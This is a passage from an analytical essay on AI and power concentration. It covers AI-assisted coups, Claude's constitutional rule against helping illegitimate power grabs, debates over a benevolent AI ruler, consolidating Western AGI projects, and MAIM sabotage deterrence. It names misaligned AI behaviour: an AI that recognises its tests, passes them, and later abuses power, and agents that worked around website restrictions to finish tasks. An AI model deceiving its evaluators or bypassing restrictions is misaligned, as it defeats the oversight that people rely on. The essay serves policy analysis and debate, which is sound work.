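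A commenter on their work added that a human coup would make an AI takeover more likely. The plotters would have to trust their AIs to take power for them, and couldn't ask many people to supervise the AIs without exposing the plot. If this is right, the dangers of a misaligned AI and an ambitious person are not entirely separate, because the person's coup would give the AI an opening.

### An AI that refuses its own maker

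If AIs replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused, developers could train the AIs to refuse instead. Anthropic has adopted this idea in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document it uses in training to describe the values it wants its model Claude to have. The legal article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution's rule on power: just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

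Few companies have told a product in writing to disobey them, and the rule partly answers the worry about coups. But it applies only to *illegitimate* power, and anyone planning to take control will probably describe the plan as legitimate. A faction within a government might say, for example, that it was preventing a rival's coup. The constitution's tests for legitimacy include whether people gain power through a fair process, remain accountable and act openly, but Claude would still have to apply them to whatever information the plotters gave it.

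The constitution also gives high priority to a rule against undermining Anthropic's legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut down Claude. This rule makes sense because an AI with bad values shouldn't be able to protect them. But the two rules together leave a gap. An executive whom Claude refused could have engineers train a version that didn't refuse, and if the order looked legitimate, the original Claude should not resist. Claude's refusal could therefore delay a plot and expose it to more people, but it couldn't stop anyone who controlled the training.

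The rule's strength depends on who controls Claude's constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changing the document or who must approve a change. An essay in Lawfare argues that treating Claude as a good person distracts from Anthropic, which builds the model, sells access to it, and holds the real power.

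The text is evidence of what Anthropic intends, and the company warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Nobody knows what Claude would do if a real faction asked for its help seizing power. The closest evidence is indirect and not very comforting, since some of Anthropic's agents have worked around restrictions on websites to finish much less important tasks.

### Could a machine be more trustworthy than a ruler?

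Supporters of a benevolent superintelligence could accept everything so far and argue that, because people are so bad at holding power, it would be better to leave no person in charge. Yudkowsky argued that a designer need not build human corruptibility into a machine. A well-designed AI would have no children to leave its power to and no need to reward allies.

People could examine an AI ruler much more thoroughly than any human candidate. Voters see a politician face only a few real temptations, usually after the election. Engineers can put copies of an AI through thousands of simulated temptations before giving it any authority. If an AI had a 0.1% chance of abusing its power in each independent and realistic test, 3,000 tests would reveal the fault about 95% of the time. But the tests might not be independent or realistic. An AI that recognised them could pass all 3,000 and still abuse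 its power afterwards, and no test can reproduce the experience of ruling the world.

The comparison is also about a finished machine, while the founders' emails are about the people who would build it. A trustworthy AI would have to come from builders who could resist the temptation to keep it for themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition is one attempt to take the choice away from the builders, but outsiders would still have to believe that the builders had used it. The strongest version of the hope is therefore an AI that many suspicious parties can inspect before it gains any power. Such an inspection would be much harder to arrange than a secret project, and it wouldn't work if the inspectors couldn't understand the design.

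### One Western project or several?

Governments may face a more immediate version of this question when deciding whether to merge the leading Western developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would end most racing between Western companies. Regulation might achieve some of the same benefit without a merger, and competition can encourage companies to expose one another's faults. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The United States could build a larger lead by pooling its computers, which would give it time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, and American politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it hard to pause it.

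Forethought thinks a single project's AI would be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer systems for a spy to break into and could call on the government's best security. But the AI would also be a much more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Forethought doesn't know which effect is larger.

A single AI project with no rivals would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public, and fewer outside experts would be able to spot a secret loyalty in the AI. The project would also work more closely with the government, so the two centres of power would start to merge. Its designers could include safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the AI and sell access to it, or banning the project from political lobbying. But selling access would then be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and the project could drop the policy once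 it was strong enough.

Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, but it calls the question very uncertain. The answer depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. A reader who put it at 90%, as some at MIRI might, could reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship for even a modest improvement in safety.

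Several projects could also become one without a merger if the leader pulled far enough ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. To prevent this, Forethought suggests that governments make the leader sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth as much effective computation as its best one. At the growth rates of early 2025, a tenfold gap is roughly eight to eleven months of progress, depending on whether one counts improvements made after training. The rule would permit a larger lead than the leading companies seem to have had recently, but it would stop the leader from pulling much further ahead, if a government could still enforce it.

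### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states would sabotage any serious bid for dominance through superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state racing to superintelligence would endanger every other state if it lost control of the system and could dominate them if it kept control, so its rivals have reason to stop it either way. Promises of good behaviour won't help, because Russia would not stake its survival on an American assurance.

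Rivals would also have the means. They could bribe insiders to corrupt the training data, hack a data centre's cooling systems or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stalemate *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They want states to preserve it by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, keeping data centres away from cities and letting others inspect them.

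This argument counts strongly against a plan to build a benevolent ruler in secret. Rivals would find it hard to tell whether the project's intentions were excellent or terrible, and they would have reason to attack it either way.

Critics doubt that the threat would actually deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state whose project is sabotaged. To see why this matters, let stopping be worth 0 and winning the race be worth W. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and C the extra cost that it imposes beyond the loss of the project. Racing is then worthwhile if

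(1 − s) × W > s × C.

If C is zero, the state should race unless sabotage is certain. With a 90% chance of sabotage, C must be at least a ninth of W to deter the state. Since W is something like control of the world, a ninth of it is an enormous penalty, and rivals could probably impose it only by attacking much more than data centres. This simple model leaves out the danger of losing control of the AI, which would make winning less attractive.

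MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage usually delays a project. If a cyberattack destroyed 11% of a project's chips, the share of Iran's centrifuges that Stuxnet may have destroyed, the remaining chips would take only about 12% longer to do the same work, which would add about three weeks to a six-month training run. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace.

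The other difficulty is knowing when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the line should be fully automated AI research, but automation increases in small steps, none of which need look like a provocation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably see how far their rivals have got. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely even though the company cooperated, and a foreign spy would presumably do worse.

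Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence has never needed precisely defined red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining "devastating", and nobody has tested them. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project and reveal the state's intentions. They also argue that the critics are mostly describing the dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that states would sabotage one another even if nobody had written a theory of it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, had compared MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM only requires a state to disable a project before it finishes.

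Both sides argue largely from analogy. In 2025, MIRI asked why states weren't already making such threats if MAIM was the default, and found little beyond export controls on chips. Governments may not yet have believed that superintelligence was near, or they may be less willing to attack than the theory requires. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at chip factories and large clusters, which are easier to monitor, while Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a halt without the threat of force. Other analysts at RAND would rather make sabotage and first strikes less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a country resilient enough to survive a rival reaching AGI first, so that it has less reason to panic. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience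 with mutual restraint and reassurance.

### The record of divided power

A balance maintained by threats of sabotage is a weak argument for divided power. Rival states fought two world wars in the twentieth century and came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Comparing this record with a benevolent singleton means weighing known faults against imagined virtues, because such a singleton exists only in theory. But the faults are serious enough that critics of a singleton can't treat the present system as safe.

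Rivalry can also make officials accept risks they would otherwise find absurd. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit, because falling behind would seem worse.

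How these dangers compare depends on time. If divided power carries a 1% chance of a catastrophic war each year, the chance of at least one such war passes 20% after 23 years. Someone might therefore prefer a single gamble on a good ruler with a 20% chance of failure. But a singleton would also face new risks every year, since somebody could capture it or its values could change. Most wars have left survivors who could rebuild and change their governments, whereas a bad singleton might, as Bostrom warned, last forever. The case for one ruler is therefore stronger for people who expect the next great war to kill everyone than for those who think humanity could recover from almost anything except a permanent tyranny.
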